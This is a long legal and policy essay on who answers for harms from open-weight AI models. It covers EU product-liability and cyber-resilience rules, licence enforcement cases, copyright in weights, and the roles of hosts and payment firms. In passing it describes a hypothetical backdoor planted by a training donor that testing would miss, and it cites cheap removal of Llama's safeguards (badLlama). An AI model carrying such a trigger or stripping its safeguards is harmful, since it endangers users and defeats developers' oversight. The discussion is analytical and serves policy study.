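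The two laws do not always agree, even for a model with an ordinary open-source licence:

| How the collective supplies the model | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Free download with a donation link | does not apply | no manufacturer, but a registered organization may be a steward |
| Paid download, with the maintainers sharing the profit | applies | the maintainers are manufacturers |
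| Paid download from a non-profit organization that spends all its earnings on its purposes | applies | no manufacturer, but the organization may be a steward |
| Paid access to a copy on the collective's own servers | applies | usually does not apply |
| Free download in return for personal data used in advertising | applies | the maintainers are manufacturers |

The third row differs because the Act exempts non-profit organizations that charge users, if they spend all earnings after costs on non-profit purposes. The Commission's example is a browser that earns money from search engines. The directive has no such exemption for software that is sold. The fourth row differs because the directive covers software however users reach it, while the Act mainly covers software they install. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance published in July, explains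 that programs running only on the supplier's machines regularly fall outside the Act. A non-profit collective that sells access to pay for its next training run could therefore have none of a manufacturer's security duties under the Act and still owe full compensation for an injury under the directive.

### Manufacturers, contributors and stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act sorts the people around free software by what they do:

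- A manufacturer develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An individual can be one.
- A contributor supplies code to software that is under someone else's responsibility, and has no duties.
- An open-source software steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. Support can mean hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development.

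According to Orrick, the Commission holds people responsible if they publish the software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. The March draft specified that permission to change the code is not enough on its own. In the example collective, the 40 contributors and 200 donors of computing power would have no duties. A maintainer who keeps a release key as a backup and takes no part in decisions might have none either.

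The Commission's first proposal, from September 2022, did not include stewards. Open-source foundations thought it would make them answer for products they had never sold. In April 2023, the Python Software Foundation, which distributes the Python programming language for free, warned that it could become liable for other people's applications. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports that critics also feared developers would stop releasing their work. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, says the steward role came out of long discussions between legislators and the open-source community. Parliament and the member states' governments reached agreement on 30 November 2023, which ITPro covered in *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*.

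The duties are light. The European Union requires every steward to have a documented security policy that encourages developers to build secure software, handle vulnerabilities well and report them voluntarily. The reporting duties depend on the support the steward provides:

| Duty | Which stewards have it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | all | 11 December 2027 |
| Cooperation with the authorities, including handing over documents on request | all | 11 December 2027 |
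| Reporting severe security incidents | those that run the project's servers or other development systems | unclear |
| Reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | those that supply engineers or otherwise help develop the software | unclear |

When a steward has to report, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Manufacturers have had to do this since 11 September 2026. The recital that sets this date refers to reporting obligations in general, but the article containing them addresses manufacturers. Stewards come under that article only through Article 24, which is not among the provisions that start early. On a literal reading, stewards don't have to report until December 2027. A steward that doesn't want to rely on that reading can report voluntarily now.

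Amendments in 2026 have not changed these dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records a new provision, applicable since 2 August, that links the AI Act's security rules to the Cyber Resilience Act, but Orrick still gave the original timetable in September.

Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act, and member states should not impose other financial penalties. A manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can tell a steward to correct a failure, but a steward that does nothing risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

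### Projects with no steward

Only a legal person can be a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, whereas the AI Act also allows an "other body" to be a provider. If an informal group gives its model away, it has no steward and none of its members is a manufacturer. Security duties begin with whoever sells a product containing the model. This is normal for free software. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a white paper for stewards whose publishers acknowledge that it does not apply to most open-source projects, because no company or foundation supports them.

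In August 2024, before the Act became law, Olle Johansson wrote to an Eclipse Foundation (2024) mailing list about a project that had no company behind it and contributors from many small firms. He sold services related to the software and asked whether they were all stewards or all manufacturers. One reply, from someone who was not a lawyer, leaned towards manufacturer. The Commission's later draft points the other way, because under it, selling optional support separately does not put free software on the market.

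An organization might also become a steward without meaning to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticizes the Commission for not clarifying whether incidental support is enough to make an organization a steward. A university that lends a collective a server may not know whether it has taken on any duties.

AI models do not fit the Act's definitions well. The Act defines software as computer code, which the Commission's draft takes to mean source code or machine code, and weights are neither. Free software must have openly shared source code, but it is unclear whether a model's source code is its weights, its training program or also its training data. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the Act and the AI Act fit together. For now, a registered collective can be more confident that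 it counts as the steward of the programs it publishes than of the weights it publishes with them.

### The weights given away

Suppose the example collective releases a new version of its model in January 2027, and the claimant lives in a country that has adopted the directive. She downloads the free weights, runs them on her home computer and gets the same dangerous advice about a painkiller.

Nobody owes her compensation under the directive, because nobody supplied the model commercially. The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so she can still bring a negligence claim against the maintainer who ignored the alarming test results. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the collective has no steward and the maintainers are not manufacturers. If they had registered an association, it might have been a steward, but a steward's duties do not include compensating people whom the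 software injures.

### The same weights in a paid app

If a firm with six employees builds the weights into a health app and sells it for €5 a month, the firm is the app's manufacturer and is responsible for all its components, including the free ones. Under the directive's recitals, the claimant can hold the firm liable for a defect in the weights, but can't hold the maintainers liable because they never placed a product on the market.

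Advice to take a tenfold overdose is probably an obvious malfunction, so the firm would have to show that the app was not defective. If the firm can't show this, it owes her the full $900,000, provided that national law compensates her pain and suffering. It could try to recover the money from the maintainers, but the directive allows such claims only against others who are liable under it, so the firm would have to sue them for negligence and overcome the disclaimer in the model's licence.

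If the maintainers had charged the firm for the weights, they would be manufacturers of a defective component, jointly and severally liable with the firm for the whole $900,000. If they counted as a small enterprise, they could have persuaded the firm to waive its right to recover from them, but the claimant could still sue them directly.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require the firm to keep its app secure. It must assess risks, check third-party components and deal with vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. If it finds a vulnerability in the model, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it develops. However, an app that recommends doses may well count as a medical device, in which case medical device rules would apply instead of the Act.

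### Can the seller check the weights?

There are good reasons to place the burden on the firm. Opponents of volunteer liability point out that it is better able to prevent the harm and insure against it. This also gives the claimant a defendant they can identify and find, and lets volunteers keep publishing without a lawyer.

The firm could also have found this particular fault cheaply. If it had asked 20 questions about medicines and the model had failed at the same 15% rate as in the collective's own test, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer would have been

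1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%.

A deliberately planted fault is harder to find by testing. If one of the pseudonymous donors had trained the model to give dangerous advice only when a question mentioned one rare brand of painkiller, the firm could ask thousands of questions without finding the fault. The Act's recitals suggest checks devised for ordinary software: looking for a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), reading the history of security updates, searching a vulnerability database or running more tests. A free model has no CE mark under the Act and may never receive an update. Garberding (2026) describes formats for listing an AI system's parts, including its architecture and datasets, but such a list would not reveal a few poisoned examples among 1.5 trillion tokens.

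A faulty model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. Once Andres Freund had traced the XZ Utils backdoor, Linux distributors could go back to an earlier version. The firm cannot find the weights that cause the fault in a model and delete them. It could fine-tune the model or filter its answers, but the fault might remain. It could also switch to another model, but that could mean rebuilding the app. The maintainers have the training records and know more about the model than the firm does, but neither law obliges them to help. A closed model would be at least as hard for the firm to inspect, but the company selling it would also be liable.

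The directive generally gives the firm a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and the claimant then bears the loss herself. Even if she wins, she may not be paid, because a firm with six employees and no insurance could go bankrupt over $900,000. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for people in her position, preferably without public money.

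## Using licences to control what others do with the model

A collective that gives its model weights away can still attach conditions to them. The licence that disclaims the maintainers' liability can also forbid medical use, or require anyone who passes the model on to name its source. If the health app company in the liver case had accepted a licence that banned medical use, it would have broken the terms by launching its app.

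A licence is a permission, so its conditions matter only to someone who needs that permission or has agreed to the terms. Only someone with the right to sue can enforce them. Programmers have litigated these points for about twenty years, mostly over code that many people wrote together.

### Model trains and the conditions of a free licence

Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company put parts of it into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of what had changed. A trial judge held that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, because the licence let anyone copy and modify the files.

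The Federal Circuit's appeal decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) depended on the difference between a condition and a covenant. A condition limits the permission, so a user who ignores it copies without a licence and infringes copyright. A covenant is a separate promise, and breaking it leads only to a contract claim. Jacobsen's licence allowed copying "provided that" users did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Katzer also argued that an owner who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect. The judges disagreed, because a free program can bring its authors a reputation, customers for other products and improvements from strangers.

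The distinction affects what an owner can win. Contract damages replace lost money, and a collective that gives its model away has usually lost none. In a copyright case, a judge can order the copying to stop. An owner who registered the work in time can also claim up to $30,000 per work without proving a loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Jacobsen settled in 2010 for $100,000 and a court order against further copying.

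Many people had worked on DecoderPro, but Katzer did not dispute that Jacobsen owned the copyright in the relevant material, and Jacobsen had registered it. The court therefore never had to work out who wrote which file.

### A Linux programmer who could not identify his share

Christoph Hellwig, a longtime Linux contributor, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015. Linux is available under version 2 of the General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes the program, or a work based on it, to offer the source code. Hellwig said VMware had combined Linux code, including his, with its own closed product.

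The regional court dismissed the case in 2016. Hellwig had pointed to the project's public change log, but the judges would not search it for him. They expected him to identify the passages he had written and show that they were original enough for copyright protection and were in VMware's product. An appeal court reached the same result in 2019, and he gave up. VMware said it would remove the disputed component anyway. Neither court decided whether the company had broken the GPL.

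The example collective's contributors would have the same trouble. Suppose one of them wrote 900 of the project's 60,000 lines of training code, and others later rewrote 700 of those. She would have to prove that some of the remaining 200 are original and that the defendant copied them. Her evidence of authorship would be the records described earlier as a way to find a defendant.

### One contributor who enforced for money

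Patrick McHardy, who once led the team behind Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, approached dozens of companies in Germany that used Linux about breaches of the GPL. He typically asked a company to sign a promise not to break the licence again and to pay a penalty if it did. He then looked for another breach and claimed the penalty. Many companies signed because the promise looked cheap, and later paid because it is difficult to comply with the licence across hundreds of products.

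Once a company had signed a contract, McHardy could enforce it without proving which lines of Linux were his. His position was weaker when he had to rely on copyright. In 2018 he withdrew a case against the electronics maker Geniatech after appeal judges in Cologne expressed doubts at the hearing.

The other Netfilter developers suspended Patrick McHardy in 2016 and later took him to court. A 2022 settlement requires a majority vote of the active core team for decisions about enforcing rights in Netfilter. A collective can put the same rule in its contributor terms from the start.

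### Television buyers and the latest Vizio ruling

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found Linux and other GPL software on it. It asked for the source code, was not satisfied with the answers and sued Vizio in 2021 as a customer, without relying on owning any of the code. DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases on the versions of the GPL involved, although the financial firm Ameriprise had raised a similar point as a customer in a 2014 counterclaim against its software supplier.

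The Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers may enforce it because they are third-party beneficiaries, people the contract is meant to benefit. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (Mitchell, 2021) explains that this theory treats the GPL as an ordinary exchange of promises, in which every recipient gets a licence from all the authors.

Vizio argued that the Conservancy's claim was really about copyright, which only an owner can enforce. Judge Sandy Leal rejected this argument in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023). Federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that only repeats one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The Conservancy wanted Vizio to hand over source code, a remedy that copyright law does not provide, so its claim had the "extra element" needed to avoid being overridden.

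Leal then applied California's three-part test for third-party beneficiaries:

1. Would the outsider in fact benefit from the contract?
2. Was providing that benefit a motivating purpose of the parties?
3. Would letting the outsider sue fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations?

Vizio disputed only the third part and warned of tens of thousands of lawsuits. Leal thought buyers could be sure of getting the code only if they could sue for it themselves, because the programmers would have to pay for a case and would gain almost nothing from it. She also noted that the GPL mentions an offer of source code to "any third party". But she left the question for trial.

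Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported on 4 December that Leal was inclined to hold that Vizio owed the organization the code. Later that month, she sided with Vizio on a narrower point in the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that, under her ruling, version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software on the device.

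In the latest ruling, on 17 February 2026, Leal departed from the tentative ruling and decided that a jury must resolve disputed facts about what the licence was intended to do. A jury must also consider a second theory, that Vizio made its own promise by offering the code in an on-screen menu and that a Conservancy employee accepted it. According to Baker Botts, the court had set the trial for August 2026, but the Software Freedom Conservancy lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in late 2026.

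A victory for the Conservancy would help someone who receives a modified model under a licence that requires modifiers to share their changes. The recipient could demand the changes directly instead of tracking down the original maintainers. However, the ruling would not bind judges in other cases, and the licence at issue expressly mentions third parties.

### Putting the rights in one place

Hellwig's problem and McHardy's both come from copyright being split among many contributors. The most thorough solution is for every contributor to assign their copyright to one organization, as the Free Software Foundation has long asked contributors to many of its programs to do. That organization can then register the work and sue over all of it. In the United States, an assignment needs a signed document. German authors cannot transfer copyright itself, but they can grant an exclusive right to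 use the work.

Volunteers often resist assigning their copyright because the new owner could later sell the project or change its licence. Some cannot assign it because their employer owns what they write. In a project as large as BigScience, collecting valid signatures could take longer than writing the code.

Many projects use a contributor licence agreement instead. Under the Apache Software Foundation's version, programmers keep their copyright and give the foundation broad permission to use and distribute their work. This protects the project if a contributor changes their mind, but it does not let the foundation sue for infringement of that code. The permission is non-exclusive, and American law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue.

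If several people have written code as a single joint work, American law generally lets any co-owner sue alone, but it also lets any co-owner grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others. A defendant could find the least committed of the example collective's 45 maintainers and contributors and buy permission to carry on.

Under community enforcement principles, copyright holders keep their copyrights but limit how they enforce them. The Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published a set in 2015 that puts compliance before money and treats lawsuits as a last resort. In 2017 many Linux developers added a promise that first-time violators who correct the problem within 30 days of a notice keep their licence. Such promises discourage profiteering only among the people who sign them.

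For the example collective, the best arrangement is probably an exclusive licence to a registered body, with a clause that returns the rights if the body abandons open release. If the collective has no such body, the maintainers can at least require a majority vote before anyone threatens a user with a lawsuit.

### The banned uses in BLOOM's licence

The GPL lets people use a program for any purpose. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid specific uses, though the "OpenRAIL" versions otherwise let anyone copy, modify and sell the model. BigScience wrote one of the first of these licences in 2022 for its model BLOOM. Its thirteen restrictions include bans on harming minors, defaming people and giving medical advice. Anyone who redistributes the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

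Companies use similar terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 lists prohibited uses and excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). The paper points out that such restrictions fail the standard definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to discriminate between users or purposes. A collective that prohibits a long list of uses could also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, which allows only proportionate restrictions on seriously risky uses.

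BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice. That clearly covers an app that recommends doses of painkillers, but it is harder to say whether it covers a fitness app that tells a user with a headache to rest and drink water. Another term forbids generating verifiably false information for the purpose of harming others, which requires proof of what the user intended. Courts tend to read ambiguous standard terms against whoever drafted them, so a broad list of bans may protect less than a few precise ones.

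BLOOM's licence also shows that it can be hard to identify who is granting permission. BigScience was not a legal entity, so a user accused of breaking the terms could ask who had granted the licence and who was suing.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

These licences are based on the assumption that the model's publisher owns rights in the weights, but it is doubtful that anyone does. American copyright protects original expression by a human author, and no person chooses any of the weights, because training sets them automatically. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, in a case about a picture whose owner named his machine as its only author.

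A developer could claim copyright in a model because people selected its data and settings, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light, but the comparison is weak. Viewers can see the photographer's choices in the picture, whereas the developer's choices affect how the model behaves, and copyright does not protect a method or a useful result. The argument is even weaker for a decentralized run in which 200 donors' machines supplied rounded changes to the model's weights and a program averaged them.

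English law might give a different answer. When a computer-generated work has no human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as its author. The maintainers could try to rely on that rule if weights count as an original literary work, but the government has consulted on abolishing it. The EU also protects databases that took a substantial investment, but weights probably don't qualify, because a database consists of independent items that people can look up individually and a single weight means nothing without the others.

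The code, documentation and model description are easier to protect than the weights because people wrote them. The collective could enforce a licence on that material against someone who copied it, but a user can often avoid copying it by running the weights with someone else's software.

Computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights and outputs mostly can't be copyrighted, so there may be nothing to license. They think legislators, not private companies, should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They also see benefits in weak enforcement, because strict terms could deter competitors and honest safety researchers.

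Copyright might not help much even if it covered the weights. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered a program that played *World of Warcraft* for its users, which the game's terms prohibited. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights. Otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. A duty to credit the authors when redistributing a model fits the reasoning in Jacobsen's case. A ban on using the model to give medical advice looks more like the ban on automated play, so it would probably be only a covenant.

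### A copy from a stranger

The collective would then have to rely on contract, which normally binds only people who agree to it. Someone who clicks "I accept" on the hosting site before downloading the weights has probably agreed, but someone who clicks a download button with the terms further down the page may not have. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that people who had downloaded free Netscape software in that way were not bound by terms they had not seen.

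Suppose the health app company accepts the licence, fine-tunes the model and gives a copy to a second company without mentioning the restrictions. The first company has broken its promise to pass them on, but the second never agreed to them. If copyright covers the weights, the second company still needs the owner's permission to copy them, and it can get that permission only on the licence's terms. If copyright does not cover them, it needs no permission and can use the model to give medical advice, subject to ordinary law. Peer-to-peer downloads have the same weakness because people can get the model without clicking to accept the licence.

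A contract can be unenforceable even between people who agreed to it. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco rejected X's attempt to use its terms to stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public posts, partly because X was creating a private copyright system over material it did not own. A collective that used a contract to forbid copying its uncopyrightable weights would face the same objection. A ban on using the model to give medical advice should fare better, because it concerns conduct that copyright law does not regulate. Leal's reasoning about the "extra element" supports that distinction. Henderson and Lemley also think bans on harmful use are easier to defend than bans on building a competing model.

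### Few attempts to enforce a model licence

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended accounts for breaches of their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Since then, no court appears to have published a judgment enforcing a use restriction against someone who downloaded a model's weights.

Developers have had opportunities to enforce their licences. Nobel and colleagues mention badLlama, a version of Meta's model without its safeguards, which "plausibly violates" Meta's licence. They report that a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. If Meta, with its large legal department, does not sue over such versions, a volunteer group is unlikely to.

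A volunteer project enforced its licence over Stockfish, a chess program that uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. In 2021 its developers sued the German company ChessBase in Munich for selling a product that was largely Stockfish with a different network, without meeting the GPL's conditions. Under a settlement the next year, ChessBase stopped distributing products containing Stockfish for twelve months and appointed someone to oversee its compliance with free-software licences. The developers were enforcing rights in source code they had written, an advantage that a model collective may lack.

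### Who could sue the health app company

If the example collective had released its model under a licence like BLOOM's, and the app company were still solvent, several people might try to enforce the licence's ban on medical advice or its conditions on redistribution.

| Claimant | What they would have to prove | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor who wrote code | which original passages are theirs, and that the company copied them in breach of a condition | the company may have used only the weights |
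| The collective, as an association | that it granted the licence, the company accepted it and then broke it | it lost no money |
| A foundation with exclusive rights | valid signed grants, and copying outside the licence | it may own rights only in the code and documents |
| A donor of computing power | ownership or a contract with the company | the donor probably has neither |
| The injured patient | that the parties meant the ban to benefit her and that letting her sue fits their expectations | the licence does not mention patients |

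The collective's claim is strongest if the company clicked to accept the licence. Since damages would be close to zero, the collective would ask for a court order to stop the company from giving medical advice. The order would have helped the patient only if the collective had obtained it before the overdose, which would have required someone to notice the app and pay a lawyer. Choi cites an industry report that found only 11% of open-source projects were actively maintained, so for many models nobody would be looking for such apps.

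The patient already has a negligence claim against the company for her physical injury, so she does not need the licence to sue. A third-party right to enforce the licence would help the woman whose bookkeeping app lost her $900,000 more, since negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. A collective could forbid unsupervised use of its model for accounting and state that people who lose money through a breach may sue. No court has tested such a clause on a model, and a company that read it might choose a different model. The clause would be easier to draft under English law, which has allowed contracts to expressly give outsiders the right to enforce a term since 1999.

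A model licence can help hold a company somewhat accountable if the company has a known address and accepted the terms, but it does very little against anyone else. EleutherAI released GPT-J under the Apache licence, which bans no uses, so the seller of WormGPT could build it on GPT-J without breaking a use restriction. A ban would be unlikely to have stopped someone who was selling a tool for crime.

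Attribution conditions may do more good than bans on use. If a licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to name its source and describe their changes, an injured person has a better chance of finding out which model a product used and who altered it. The collective should attach that condition to its code and documentation as well as the weights, because its copyright in the weights is much more doubtful.

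A licence's ban on medical use may count as a warning in a negligence case even if nobody can enforce it, so a jury might assign more of the responsibility to the app company. But the ban would also show that the maintainers foresaw medical use. It would probably do little for the maintainer who ignored the alarming test results, because one general ban in a list of thirteen would not have told the company that the model had failed a test.

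## Turning to hosts, payment firms and deployers

A model licence doesn't help the woman with the damaged liver if she cannot find the maintainers and the app company has gone bankrupt. But other businesses helped the model reach her. A hosting site stored the weights, a cloud company may have supplied the computers that ran them, and a payment firm collected the app's subscriptions. She can find these businesses, and each could have stopped some of the model's use without knowing who had trained it.

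An American hosting site can delete a model the day someone complains, but a court can seldom make the site pay compensation for having hosted it.

### Choi's case for "code banks"

Choi would impose a duty of care on the sites that host open-source projects as well as on the people who write them. He calls these sites "code banks", by analogy with blood banks. Claimants can easily identify them, and one company can check thousands of projects with the same tools. Lawyers call whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and Choi thinks that for some checks this is the platform. He suggests several duties:

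- verifying the identity of people who publish
- scanning for known vulnerabilities and listing each project's components
- removing harmful material
- requiring more than one maintainer for critical projects, or warning users that a project may soon be abandoned

A site's liability would depend on whether it had taken reasonable care over its own checks, so it would not automatically be liable for its users' mistakes. Choi would allow courts to expect more of a large commercial platform than of a volunteer.

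Identity checks would help the patient most. If the hosting site knew the maintainers' legal names, she could subpoena them instead of tracing network addresses. The checks would be less useful against whoever was behind JiaT75 in the XZ Utils attack, since people with that much patience can probably get false identity documents. Choi accepts that people could still publish on their own sites or abroad, but expects fewer users to find their work there.

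Scanning reveals less about weights than about code. A scanner can look for hidden commands that some model files run when a program opens them. But it cannot tell from the weights that a model will recommend ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, so the site would have to test the model by asking it questions. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and the chip maker NVIDIA has agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). If a medical safety test cost $2,000, testing every model would cost about $6 billion, nearly half the purchase price. Testing the 10,000 most popular would cost $20 million. A duty to test only widely used models is therefore much more realistic.

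### American protections for hosts

Choi's proposal would face an obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Complaining to the website does little to change this protection. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable for defamatory posts even if it had been slow to remove them after a complaint.

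Suppose the pharmacist who noticed the dangerous doses had written to the hosting site, and the site had done nothing. If the patient sued, the site would argue that the collective supplied the file and that leaving it up was a publishing decision. Whether weights count as "information" is unsettled, but the word is broad.

The patient could try to base her claim on something other than publishing. In 2016 another appeals court let a woman sue a networking site for models because it allegedly knew that two men were using it to find victims and did not warn her. A warning would not have required the site to remove or change anything its users had posted. The patient could similarly argue that the host should have put the pharmacist's warning on the model's page, although she never visited that page.

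The patient could also sue over the site's design. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a California case against Meta in which the judge held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not product features such as beauty filters. In a case against TikTok, an appeals court treated the videos an algorithm recommended as the company's own expression. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. A site that recommended the collective's model would be more exposed than one that only stored the file. The patient would probably lose a claim over an ordinary download page, which looks much more like publishing than a beauty filter does.

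Section 230 does not cover copyright. For that, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects hosts that follow a notice-and-takedown procedure:

1. The copyright owner sends the site a notice identifying the work and the file.
2. The site promptly removes the file and tells the person who uploaded it.
3. The uploader can object in a counter-notice, which must include a name and address and consent to a federal court's jurisdiction.
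4. If the owner doesn't sue, the site restores the file after 10 to 14 business days.

The host must also act against repeat infringers. Getting a removed model restored is awkward for a collective, because its pseudonymous maintainers have to identify themselves even if the model is lawful.

The patient can't use this procedure because the complaint isn't about copyright. Even a novelist whose books were in the training data would have to show that the weights contain a copy of them. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that a language model did contain copies of song lyrics it had memorized. Both were first-instance rulings.

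### Notices under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to every host that offers services in the EU, wherever it is based. A host is not liable for what users store if it does not know the material is illegal. Unlike in the United States, a complaint can end this protection. Anyone can send a notice that gives the file's address and explains why the file is illegal. If a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as knowledge, and the host has to act promptly. A host that ignores such a notice loses the protection, though a claimant must still show that national law makes the host liable.

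A notice about a model tuned to undress people in photographs is fairly strong now that the AI Act bans such systems, though it is unclear whether the ban covers weights alone. The pharmacist's complaint is much weaker, because bad medical advice alone does not make a model illegal to publish. The site could still remove the model under its own terms.

The Act also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. A European version of Choi's proposal could require identity checks, but requiring hosts to scan every upload for harmful content would probably conflict with that rule.

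Uploaders have more rights in the EU than in the United States, where Section 230 also protects hosts that remove material in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must give reasons for a removal, whether it relied on the law or its own rules. All but the smaller platforms must offer a free internal appeal. The uploader can then go to a certified outside body, although its decision is not binding. A host that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

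### Fast and slow removals

Hosts have acted quickly on some complaints. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model on Hugging Face containing a hidden program that would have let an outsider control the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report, and Amazon's cloud division took action over the server that the program contacted.

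Deepfake models have stayed up much longer. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some models of real people remained on the site for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Malware may be easier to judge, because an engineer can run the file and see what it does. Whether a model of an actress is meant for pornography or for fan art depends on how its author describes it and what people make with it.

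In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women. Four years later, a campaign group reported finding its code on GitHub again. GitHub has also removed too much. In 2020, it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program a few weeks later and set aside $1 million to help developers fight unjustified demands, a kind of support most collectives could not count on.

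### Cloud and inference providers

Many people use models through an inference provider instead of downloading them. The provider is a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and usually charges by use. Like a maintainer who runs a paid endpoint, it has far more control than a site that only stores the file. It would also have trouble using Section 230 as a defence, because the machines it runs produced the harmful answer.

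In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose creators advertised them for purposes that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Two inference providers offered access to 3,930 of them. By persuading those two companies to stop, a regulator could have made these models harder to use without tracing any of their creators.

But such companies are replaceable. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, also let visitors generate images, which a company called OctoML produced on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* followed an investigation that found OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML later stopped working with Civitai, which soon said it had a potential replacement.

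A company that runs its own model is even easier to pursue. In January 2026, plaintiffs sued xAI in a California federal court over sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot Grok, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports. They did not have to subpoena anyone to find out whom to sue, though they still have to prove that xAI failed to take proper precautions.

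### Payment firms and Civitai's rules

Payment firms have changed hosting sites' rules faster than lawmakers have. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024. Its users could post "bounties", paid requests for a particular model or image. The paper examined 4,847 bounties and found 323 that asked for deepfakes of real people. Some of those 323 asked for explicit material, which Civitai's rules already prohibited.

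In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from its card payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor the following month, so from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships.

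The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said that prospective payment partners required the removal and that the site had to finish it within the week. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities and applied "regardless of context or rating", so it included a politician's face in a harmless cartoon as well as pornography.

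That July another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls the payment companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. These companies have been inconsistent: according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, Stripe had earlier refused to serve the adult industry while processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography. The Digital Services Act lets an uploader in the EU appeal against a hosting site's decision, but not against the payment firm that demanded it.

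In interviews by Kang and colleagues, 12 of the 19 model creators wanted platforms to act firmly against seriously harmful models. The other seven objected to strict policies. One made football memes from pictures of players and thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him. Several creators wanted detailed guidelines that applied equally to everyone. Twelve of the 19 shared models on private Discord servers, and six of them shared models nowhere else, so a rule on Civitai would not have affected those six.

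### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and its users organized an archive on Discord. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That may have been a minority of the banned models, since 5,000 is about 15% of the 33,804 add-on models of real people that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted on Civitai before the ban. People outside the archive effort also had copies.

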